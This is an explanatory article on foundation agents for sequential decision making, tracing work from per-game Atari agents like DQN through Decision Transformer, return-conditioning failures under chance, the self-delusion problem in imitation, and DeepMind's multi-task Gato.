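# Foundation agents for sequential decision making

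## Before 2021: one agent trained for each task

A foundation agent is a proposed kind of AI system in which one pretrained model makes decisions across many tasks, environments and bodies. Sequential decision making covers problems where a system has to choose repeatedly and each choice affects what it faces next, such as playing a video game, steering a robot arm or treating a patient over several weeks. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, defined foundation agents as an alternative to the usual practice of training a separate, task-specific agent for each problem. They also distinguished foundation agents from LLM-based agents, which make decisions mainly with a large language model (a network trained on huge amounts of text).

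### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually write a decision problem down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Take the 1970s Atari game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball up at rows of bricks. As an MDP it has five parts:

- A set of states. A state is a full description of the situation: the position of the paddle, the position and direction of the ball, the bricks that remain.
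- A set of actions: move left, move right, launch the ball, do nothing.
- A transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Moving left shifts the paddle while the ball carries on along its path.
- A reward function R(s, a), a number that follows each action. In Breakout this is the points for any brick broken on that step, so it is usually zero.
- A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

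The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. The return from time t is the discounted sum of rewards from then on, r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + .... If γ is 0.99, breaking a one-point brick 20 steps after the paddle hits the ball adds about 0.82 to the return from the time of the hit. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected return.

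A single screen of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the player never observes the state directly. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case by adding a set of observations and a function E(o | s), the probability of observation o in state s. The policy then has to base each action on the history of observations and actions. Two successive screens are enough to show the ball's direction, but a robot looking for a cup it passed ten minutes ago needs a much longer history.

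### Learning by trial and learning by example

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The agent starts with more or less random actions, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, describe two main families of method. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, and they need a lot of interaction because the return from any single run is noisy. Value-based methods instead learn a function Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. The policy simply picks the action with the highest Q. The best-known value-based method, Q-learning, updates its estimate after each step:

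Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next state. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. When a brick breaks in Breakout, the update raises the value of the step just before the break. On later visits it raises the value of the step before that, and so on back to the moment when the paddle hit the ball.

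Imitation learning trains an agent on recorded expert demonstrations and needs no reward. Its most common form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action a from the state s. It does this by minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs, which is small when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions. For Breakout, a network would learn to predict the next joystick movement from hours of a good player's recorded play. Because the agent learns from recordings, it makes no mistakes in the world during training, which matters when it will control a robot or treat a patient. But someone has to supply the demonstrations, and the objective does not favour doing better than the demonstrator.

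### Deep Q-learning on Atari

The standard example of a task-specific agent is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) tested on seven Atari games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its input is the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked, which gives the network information about movement. Its output is one number per available action, the estimated Q. During training, the agent usually took the action with the highest number but sometimes took a random one, and the random share fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. The algorithm used experience replay, storing the most recent million frames of experience and training on random samples from them. Random sampling broke up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and storage allowed each piece of experience to be used in several updates. DQN beat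 all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture, algorithm and settings for all seven games, but trained a new network for each one. Each network started from random weights and learned from its game alone, for 10 million frames. Later work trained for longer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), training took 200 million frames per game, or about a week on one graphics processor. That many frames last about 38 days when played at normal speed, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017).

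A network trained to play Breakout could not simply be reused for another Atari game. The most obvious obstacle is the output layer, which has one unit for each valid action. The seven games had between 4 and 18 valid actions, so a network with four outputs could not represent all the actions in a game with 18. Even where the numbers match, the unit that estimated the value of "move right" in Breakout may correspond to "fire" in another game, and its estimates are based on the points Breakout gives for bricks. The lower layers have also adapted to the look of paddles and balls. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) similarly describes the Atari work as using one architecture and training procedure for every game, but producing no trained network that could play a second game well.

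There were exceptions before 2021. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) lists a handful of attempts to train one agent to play several games, and describes that problem as harder, with fewer known successes. Training separately for each game also continues. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports five separate runs per game at 200 million frames each.

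### Three difficulties

Generalisation is performance on tasks, environments or bodies that were absent from training. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) trained an agent on Breakout until it scored 302, then drew a rectangle in the background. The rules and the path of the ball stayed the same, but the score fell to 3. It fell to 0 when they drew diagonal lines instead. Training the agent further on the altered game took at least as long as training from scratch. They then trained a second network to redraw the altered screens in the style of the original game. Using these redrawn screens, the original agent scored between 300 and 362 on the four variants they tried, without further training. So the agent could still return the ball, but it couldn't recognise the situation when the screen looked slightly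 different.

Farebrother and colleagues tested networks on alternative modes that the games' original designers had built in to entertain people, which avoids the suspicion that researchers picked changes that happen to confuse a network. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of Space Invaders and tested it on a mode in which the protective shields slide from side to side. It scored 259, against 754 for a network trained on that mode from the start. Their results on reusing trained weights were more hopeful than those of Gamrian and Goldberg. When they added regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, further training on a related mode of the same game was considerably faster than training from scratch.

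The problem has persisted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) found that agents' scores dropped when games were made easier. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the height of the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from it. If the opponent stays still after its shot, the game is no harder for a person, but the agent loses its cue. Across 15 games, IMPALA, the most robust deep agent, lost more than half its performance on 10, while people who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13. Agents that first identify the objects on the screen did better, especially when colours changed, but most gameplay changes still greatly reduced their performance.

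Sample efficiency is how little interaction an agent needs to reach a given performance. On Atari, each DQN-style network played for 38 days, while Blüml and colleagues gave their human players a quarter of an hour. Sample efficiency has proved easier to improve than generalisation. The Atari 100k benchmark, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) uses, allows 400,000 frames per game, which is just under two hours of play and a five-hundredth of what the DQN-style networks used. The best method on it in July 2025, EfficientZero V2, searches ahead through possible moves before every action. Methods of this kind still learn each game separately, so much of the inefficiency in the 2015 figures came from the algorithms and can be removed without pretraining across tasks. However, these methods still start from nothing on each new game.

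Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1961, and stress how hard it is to tell a good decision from good luck when feedback comes late. The usual illustration is the Atari game Skiing. The player steers between gates down a slope, and the only reward comes at the bottom, where each missed gate lowers it. *Agent57* (2020), which introduced the first deep agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, describes Skiing as the canonical hard case. The game is hard because the Q-learning update above moves information back one step at a time, and with γ at 0.99 a penalty 1,000 steps away shrinks to about 0.004% of its size.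 Agent57 did reach human level on Skiing, but its best run needed 43.5 billion steps, according to *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021). That is more than two hundred times the number of steps usually allowed for a game.

### Foundation models and the missing common format

While Atari researchers were training one network per game, language researchers had moved to adapting one model to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The broad training is generally self-supervised, which means that the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a network learns to predict the next word of a text. People then adapt the model by fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples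 from the new task and changes the weights. Prompting puts instructions, perhaps with a few examples, into the input and leaves the weights unchanged. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, could do many tasks passably from a prompt, without explicit training on most of them.

Yang and colleagues point out that the internet holds many articles and videos about how to play Atari games, but an agent that learns from scratch uses none of them.

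Language tasks, however, can be put into a common format, which decision problems lack. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) gave every language task text as input and text as output. For translation, the input is an English sentence and the output a German one; for judging a film review, the output is the word "positive" or "negative". The same model, training objective and procedure for producing output then work for all of them. Breakout and a robot arm share no such format. Breakout has a small screen and four discrete actions, the arm has cameras, joint angles and continuous motor commands, and their rewards are unrelated. The problem arises even within a single task, such as Yang and colleagues' example of cutting an apple. Recordings from two different robots, or from a robot and a person, are hard to combine into one training set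 because the bodies differ, and so do their observations and actions. Robotics researchers call the body an agent controls, with its particular sensors and motors, its embodiment.

### Three characteristics of a foundation agent

One of the three characteristics Liu and colleagues gave the foundation agent is a unified representation, a common format for the states, actions, feedback and dynamics of different tasks. It would put Breakout's screen and joystick moves, and the robot's camera images and motor commands, into a form that a single network can process. Gamrian and Goldberg's redrawn screens are a small example, since an old skill worked again once the new input took a familiar form. From 2021, researchers pursued a much more general version by treating whole trajectories as sequences to predict.

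A unified policy interface specifies the task and reads out the action in the same way for every task and domain. DQN has no task input; the reward used in training fixes its task. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the more general policy as π(a | h, g), where h is the history of observations and actions and g is the task. Zhu seeks a single policy that maximizes expected reward across many environments and tasks. The embodiment can be another variable. A shared input format does not guarantee a unified interface, because a network could read every task in the same format and still need a new output layer for each.

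Interactive decision-making means choosing actions that change what the agent observes next, under uncertainty and sometimes among other agents. DQN already does this for one player in one game. A language model trained only to continue fixed texts is not trained to do this, because its predictions during training don't change the text that follows. The definition therefore requires a system that acts and has the breadth of a foundation model.

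Liu and colleagues expect such an agent to do better on all three difficulties. The argument is most direct for sample efficiency, because experience from one task could reduce the training needed for the next, and for generalisation, because varied training makes it harder to rely on a cue like the opponent's paddle in Pong. The argument is weaker for credit assignment, because although a common format would let a network learn from Skiing alongside a thousand other tasks, the reward in Skiing would still arrive only at the bottom of the slope.

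## 2021: decisions treated as sequence prediction

In June 2021 two groups of researchers, both with members at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a common format for decision problems. They wrote each trajectory as a sequence and trained a network to predict the next item, as language researchers do with text. Both used the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. A transformer divides its input into units called tokens. At each token it computes a weighted combination of that token and the ones before it, so information from the start of a long sequence can affect the output directly.

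Both groups worked on offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm has to find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without trying out actions of its own. The recordings often come from mediocre players, so plain behavioural cloning would give a mediocre policy.

### Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) added one input to behavioural cloning, the return that followed each recorded action. A user can then ask for the actions that went with high returns.

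1. Compute the return-to-go at every step of every recorded trajectory. This is the return from that step on, without discounting. If a four-step trajectory earned rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 3, 2 and 2.
2. Write the trajectory as the sequence R(1), s(1), a(1), R(2), s(2), a(2), ..., where R is the return-to-go, s the state and a the action. The return comes before the action because the network has to predict the action from it. The network reads the most recent K steps, which make 3K tokens. K was 30 for most of the Atari games.
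3. Train the network to predict each action from the tokens before it. For discrete actions, the loss is the average of −log π(a(t) | R(1), s(1), a(1), ..., R(t), s(t)), which is the behavioural-cloning loss with the returns and the history added. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, it is the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action.
4. To act, supply a target return and the first state. The network outputs an action, the environment gives back a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step. With a target of 3 and rewards of 0 and 1 on the first two steps, the network reads a return-to-go of 2 on the third, just as it did in training.

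The method does not estimate a Q function. The target return serves as a simple policy interface, taking the place of the task g in Zhu's notation π(a | h, g). But it specifies only how well to play, and the game stays fixed. Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and networks trained on many games at once followed in 2022.

For the Atari tests, Decision Transformer was trained on 1% of the experience that a DQN agent had gathered in training, or 500,000 steps per game. It was compared mainly with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a form of Q-learning that keeps its value estimates low to avoid overrating actions that are rare in the recordings. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout and CQL scored 211.1, but Decision Transformer's standard deviation across three training runs was 97.5. The two were close on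 Pong (106.1 against 111.9) and both very weak on Seaquest. On Qbert, Decision Transformer scored 15.4 and CQL scored 104.2.

On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over nine datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots, compared with 63.9 for CQL. Chen and colleagues took the CQL figures from the original CQL paper. In the other Berkeley group's comparison, which used version 2 of the datasets, CQL averaged 77.6 and Decision Transformer still averaged 74.7. Decision Transformer therefore seems to have roughly matched the best existing method, despite being much simpler.

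The results on credit assignment were more striking. In a small grid game called Key-to-Door, the agent can pick up a key in the first room before crossing an empty room to reach a door in the third. It earns a reward at the door only if it took the key. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of games and CQL in 13.3%. Q-learning has to pass the reward back through every step in the empty room, while the return-to-go links the final result directly to the step where the agent took the key. In another test, Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of each run of a hopping robot. On one dataset, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's barely changed.

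However, the transformer may have contributed little to this result. Behavioural cloning on only the successful Key-to-Door trajectories scored 95.1%. Both methods used information about how each trajectory ended, and both needed some trajectories that ended well. Random play reached the door with the key about 3% of the time, but in a game like Skiing it would rarely produce a good run.

### Trajectory Transformer

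Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, trained their network to predict the states and rewards in a trajectory as well as the actions. Their Trajectory Transformer first divides each number's range into intervals and replaces the number with a token for the interval it falls in. A robot whose state has 11 numbers and whose action has 3 therefore needs 15 tokens per step, including one for the reward. Training maximizes the log-probability of each token given the ones before it, as in language modeling.

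Because the network predicts what the environment will do, it can be used to plan. Janner and colleagues used beam search, a standard way of finding likely sentences, which extends several partial sequences in parallel and keeps only the best few after each extension. Instead of keeping the most probable sequences, as is done for text, they kept those with the highest predicted reward so far plus predicted return from there on. To predict that return, they added the return-to-go to the training sequences. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, and the search starts again from the new state. The candidate actions come from the network's predictions, so the plans stay close to behaviour in the recordings.

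For a simulated humanoid, the network's predicted 100-step trajectories looked the same as real ones, while a conventional model that predicts one step at a time lost accuracy within a few dozen steps. On the nine D4RL datasets, the better of two versions averaged 78.9, slightly ahead of CQL.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. Few recordings show a complete route, so the agent has to combine pieces of different ones. Decision Transformer averaged 11.8 and scored zero on every maze but the smallest. Janner and colleagues reached 84.0, but only by guiding the beam search with a Q function from another method, which scored 63.2 on its own. Q-learning therefore still contributed something that sequence prediction did not. With a long history, planning also took up to several seconds per action, which is too slow for real-time control of most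 robots.

Decision Transformer's sequence covers the states, actions and feedback in the unified representation that Liu and colleagues later described. Trajectory Transformer's sequence also covers the dynamics.

### Asking for a high return when outcomes are random

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. B's average reward is 0.5, half of A's. A user who wants the best result might train Decision Transformer on recordings of both actions and ask for a return of 10.

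Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what policy this produces with unlimited data and a perfect fit. It follows from Bayes' rule:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the target return and β is the policy that produced the recordings. The formula raises the probability of an action if the return g followed it more often than average. If the recordings contain A and B equally often, a return of 10 follows B with probability 0.05 and A with probability 0, so its overall probability is 0.025. The probability of choosing B is therefore 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.025 = 1. The policy picks B every time and gets an average return of 0.5. It would do the same if B made up only one in a thousand recordings, because only B was ever followed by a 10.

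In this case the user could ask for 1 and get A. But sometimes no target works, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with a case like the following. Two actions each give a reward of 1 or 0. The better action gives 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the recordings, while the worse one gives 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%. If the user asks for 1, the policy weights each action by its share of the recordings times its probability of giving 1, which is 0.09 for both. It therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always choosing the better one would average 0.9. Asking for 0 is worse, because the policy then chooses the better action only about 1% of the time.

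Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, confirmed the problem in trained networks. In their gambling game, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. Decision Transformer scored about −0.02 at best, even with a tuned target, while CQL found the safe action and scored 1. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, increasing the training data from 5% to all five million frames did not improve the return-conditioned agent. Paster et al. point out that Atari games and the D4RL robot tasks are nearly deterministic, so the standard benchmarks had hidden the weakness.

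### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method comes close to its target under three conditions:

- Coverage. From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded trajectories achieve the target return.
- Near-determinism. At each step, the chance that the reward or next state differs from its usual value is at most ε.
- Consistency. The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer.

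The expected shortfall from the target is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H², where H is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. If ε is zero, the shortfall is zero, and asking for the best achievable return gives an optimal policy. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall over 10 steps is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps the bound is 120, which guarantees nothing because the return cannot exceed 100.

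Coverage can fail even in a deterministic environment. In one experiment, a point moved around a plane with a rewarded goal region inside a larger ring of penalties. The recorded random walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so almost none had a positive return. The return-conditioned methods never learned to get one. Q-learning needs the recordings to cover each step of a good route, but the steps can come from different trajectories.

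The difference is clearest in stitching, which means combining parts of separate recordings. In a maze, for example, some recordings might go from the entrance to a junction and then turn the wrong way, while others start elsewhere, pass the same junction and reach the prize. Q-learning gives the junction a high value because of the successful recordings, then passes that value back to the entrance. Return conditioning has no recording that links the entrance to the prize. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that it can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data, which fits Decision Transformer's zeros on the larger mazes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls stitching the central limitation and covers several later variants designed to reduce it.

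The ranking could reverse when the recordings were few but good. On 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, the return-conditioned methods beat a simple value-based method, which was unstable with so little data. With 5,000 trajectories, the value-based method recovered. Return conditioning is still in use. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conditions on several returns at once, so that a user can set a separate target for each objective.

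### Two repairs for chance

ESPER, Paster and colleagues' fix, replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of similar trajectories. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters, and a second tries to predict each next state from the history and the cluster label. Training adjusts the clusters to make this prediction harder, which removes information about lucky events from the labels. An additional loss term keeps information about the agent's actions in them. ESPER then trains a Decision Transformer using each cluster's average return as the target for its trajectories. In the example above, all the B trajectories would fall into one cluster with an average return of 0.5, and all the A trajectories into another with an average of 1. The highest available target is now 1, which leads the model to choose A. ESPER scored 1 on the gambling game and 0.81 on 2048, where CQL scored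 0.70 and Decision Transformer 0.57.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that an average return can still merge two very different behaviours with the same value, and that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards. They condition the policy on a learned code z that summarises the future of the trajectory. A constraint sets the mutual information between z and each reward and next state to zero, given the history and the action, so z may record that the agent chose B, but not that B led to a high reward. To act, the method samples many values of z, estimates the expected return of each with a learned value function V(z), and conditions the policy on the best.

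They prove that the policy's true expected return then equals V(z), assuming that the recordings match the environment and the networks fit perfectly. In a test on a two-action problem like the one above, return conditioning favored neither action, while the new method came close to the best possible score. The new method still can't stitch, however. Both repairs also require learning a model that predicts average returns, which brings back some of the machinery that Decision Transformer had removed.

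### The delusion problem

A different failure arises when the recorded expert knew something the recordings don't show. In *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain how a network that imitates such an expert can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew.

In a simple example, an expert chooses between two levers. The good lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the bad one with probability 0.2, and each lever is equally likely to be the good one. The expert knows which is good and always pulls it. A sequence model trained on many recorded games correctly learns that the lever the expert pulls is the good one. If the expert pulls the left lever and gets nothing, the left lever is still the good one because the expert was only unlucky.

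When the model plays, it has no information about the levers, so it pulls left or right with probability 0.5 each. Suppose it pulls left and gets nothing. If it treats this pull like one of the expert's, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply three probabilities for each possibility: the prior, the probability that the expert would pull left, and the probability of no payout.

P(left is good | pulled left, no payout) = (0.5 × 1 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 × 0.8) = 1

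The value is zero because the expert never pulls left when right is good. It stays zero however many pulls fail, so the model pulls left for the rest of the game. Its choice is correct half the time, and it averages 0.5 per pull, no better than guessing, while the expert averages 0.8.

The error is that the model's pull was a guess, and a guess carries no information about which lever is good. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the pull as an intervention, written do(a) in the mathematics of causation, which removes the middle factor:

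P(left is good | do(pull left), no payout) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

An agent that imitates the expert on this basis pulls right next time with probability 0.8. This strategy, called Thompson sampling, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Under broad conditions, it converges to what the informed expert would do.

The problem can appear even when the expert is imperfect. In a demonstration with five levers, the expert pulls the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best lever gives a reward with probability 0.75, and the others with probability 0.25. If a model counts its own pulls as evidence, each pull multiplies the odds in favour of that lever over any other by 6, and a missing reward divides them by 3, so even an unrewarded pull doubles the odds. Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round games for this model,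 and in two of them it ended up mostly repeating a wrong lever. A model that treated its pulls as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best lever in all three of its games.

They note that return conditioning has a related problem. Asking for a return of 10 conditions the model on the coming gamble succeeding, though nobody knows whether it will.

The delusion matters less when the agent can see more of what the expert knew. If its observations reveal all of it, the two calculations agree. A network that plays Breakout from the screen sees much the same as the player it imitates. The risk is greater for a robot trained on demonstrations by someone who knew where the cup was, or a language model trained on text by people who had looked up the facts.

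### Training on the agent's own actions

Ortega and colleagues' remedy needs the expert to be present during training. The agent chooses and pulls a lever, and the expert then names the lever they would have pulled. The loss is the negative log of the probability the agent gave to the expert's lever, but the history records the agent's pull. In games where the agent guessed left and got nothing, the right-hand lever is the good one 80% of the time. The expert therefore names it in 80% of those games, and the network learns the correct answer.

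Recordings alone can't provide this, because once the agent departs from the recorded action, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that starts with the agent's action doesn't help, because the other lever may have been the good one in that game. Ortega and colleagues stress that a larger dataset would not remove the problem, and in 2021 they left the purely offline case open.

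Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that the agent doesn't need the expert if it can act and see the results. They train a model on trajectories, condition it on success, let it act, and train it again on what it did. In the agent's own data, pulling the left lever is no longer correlated with left being good, so the pull no longer gives false evidence that left is good.

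They also describe a related fault. In one game, the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, because most of them choose a heart later. A model trained on random play and conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would play the remaining rounds perfectly. Its first move reflects the expected mistakes of other players. Each retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on.

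For tasks that end in success or failure, Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in the limit. They also trained Decision Transformers on simple games and found fewer delusions after retraining. Repeating the process also fixes one of the failures under chance, where the better action succeeds with probability 0.9 but is rare in the recordings. The probability of choosing that action rises to 50% after the first round, 90% after the second and almost 99% after the third. The example of A and B isn't fixed, because if the user keeps asking for 10, B remains the only action that ever delivers it.

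These results support including interactive decision-making in the definition of a foundation agent, because they show that experience of acting can remove errors that a larger network or more recordings would not.

### Language models and their own mistakes

A language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so the argument should apply to language models too. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. Because people who named an author in the training data usually knew who it was, the model may then continue as if the guess were correct. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on its own answers, reduces the problem, but their experiments did not include language models.

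Tests on language models have mostly looked at a related effect, whether mistakes in a model's earlier output lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one per turn. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected. That fits the account of Douglas and colleagues, since such models are typically trained by reinforcement learning on their own output, but the extra reasoning could also explain it.

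*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) offers similar evidence. When researchers planted errors in the models' own reasoning, only DeepSeek's R1, a thinking model, avoided a substantial loss of accuracy.

Later work suggests that the problem remains. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the input lowered performance by 10–20%. The new answers also repeated the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful checking removed the effect, and more training removed only part of it. The effect also varies between models. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), GPT-4.1's success rate on a spatial-reasoning problem barely predicted how well it did once its earlier turns contained errors (a correlation of 0.13), while Gemini 2.5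 Pro's success rate was a good predictor (0.73).

The closest match to Ortega and colleagues' levers is in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which tested language models on similar games. Smaller models tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in their history, regardless of its reward. The largest model tested for this, with 27 billion parameters, did not, but it settled too early on the best action it had tried. The researchers attribute the repetition to pretraining on text and propose reinforcement learning as the remedy. The models could be inferring that an expert chose the repeated action, or they could simply be copying it. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could show a model the same pull twice, once as an informed expert's choice and once as the model's own guess, and see whether only the expert's pull changes what the model does next.

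## 2022–2023: one network for hundreds of tasks

The sequence models of 2021 gave researchers a common way to write down decision problems, but each trained network still handled one game or one simulated robot. In May 2022, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022), from DeepMind, presented Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum et al., 2022), from Google Research, presented a single network trained to play 41 Atari games that same month.

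### How Gato turns everything into tokens

Gato handles such different tasks by converting all of their data into one kind of sequence. The conversion depends on the type of data:

- Text. A standard tokeniser splits it into words and parts of words, each with a number from 0 to 31,999.
- Images. Gato cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and takes them in reading order. A small network turns each patch directly into a vector, so patches need no number.
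- Button presses. These are already whole numbers.
- Continuous values, such as joint angles and motor commands. Gato divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal intervals, numbered 32,000 to 33,023, and replaces each value with the number of its interval.

Motor commands already lie between −1 and 1, but sensor readings can be any size. Gato therefore squashes each reading x first:

F(x) = sign(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

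This gives small readings finer intervals than large ones. A joint reading of 2, for example, becomes 0.52 and then token 32,779.

Each step of a trajectory consists of observation tokens, a separator and action tokens, followed directly by the next step. DQN needed a separate output for each valid action in its game, whereas Gato can produce a joystick move or a motor command with the same output layer, one token at a time. The same token can mean a torque at the elbow of one robot and a speed for another, so the network has to infer its meaning from the rest of the sequence.

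The format uses a lot of tokens. Suppose a robot arm has a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels, seven joint readings and seven motor commands. The image is split into 16 patches, so with the separator each step takes 16 + 7 + 1 + 7 = 31 tokens. Gato's window of 1,024 tokens holds 33 such steps, or less than two seconds at 20 steps a second. A robot looking for a cup it passed ten minutes ago would need a window of 12,000 steps. For their tests on a real robot, Reed and colleagues cut the history to a single step.

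Gato learns by predicting the next token, but only some of the tokens count toward the loss:

L = − Σ m(k) log P(x(k) | x(1), ..., x(k−1))

Here x(k) is the token at position k. The mask m(k) is 1 for text and actions, and 0 for everything else. In the robot example, seven of the 31 tokens contribute to the loss. Gato is therefore a behavioural-cloning agent with a very general input format, and it does not learn to predict future observations.

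### Telling the network which task to do

Two tasks can look the same at the start. If a robot arm faces a table with a drawer and a button, the image doesn't show which one the arm should use. A policy for many tasks therefore needs the task as an input, which is g in Zhu's π(a | h, g). Gato gets it from a demonstration.

Reed and colleagues began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from another episode by the same expert on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, which shows the goal, and the other half from a random point. To run Gato on a task, the program supplies a prompt from a successful demonstration, followed by the first observation. Gato outputs the action tokens, the environment returns a new observation, and the program adds both to the sequence. The default prompt was the first 1,024 tokens of a demonstration, which fill the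 whole context window, so Reed and colleagues added a memory for running Gato that carries information from earlier windows.

Specifying a task with a demonstration is more general than specifying a target return, as Decision Transformer does, because a demonstration can show any task that someone can record. But it is awkward, because the user needs a successful example before the agent can start.

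*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching et al., 2024) left out the demonstration. Its agent, JAT, has to identify the task from its observations and rewards. It usually can, because a Breakout screen doesn't look like a Pong screen. But in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, every task uses the same format for observations and actions. JAT reached expert level on a fair number of these tasks but learned nothing on some others, such as putting a ball through a basketball hoop. Gallouédec and colleagues suspected that the agent could not identify the task, but they had not confirmed this.

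### How well one network fits many tasks

Gato scored more than 50% on over 450 of 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is a random agent's score and 100% is the expert's. Its average varied a lot between domains. According to figures that Gallouédec and colleagues collected, it was 93.2% on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, 87.0% on Meta-World, and 30.9% on Atari. Reed and colleagues also trained versions with 79 million and 364 million parameters. Larger versions scored higher after the same number of training tokens.

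Most of the experts were specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on one task. On Atari they still played better than Gato. Gato's own training took about four days, but the specialists had to be trained first, so Gato did not reduce the interaction needed to learn these tasks. The specialists had also done the credit assignment, so Gato only had to copy the actions they had found to work.

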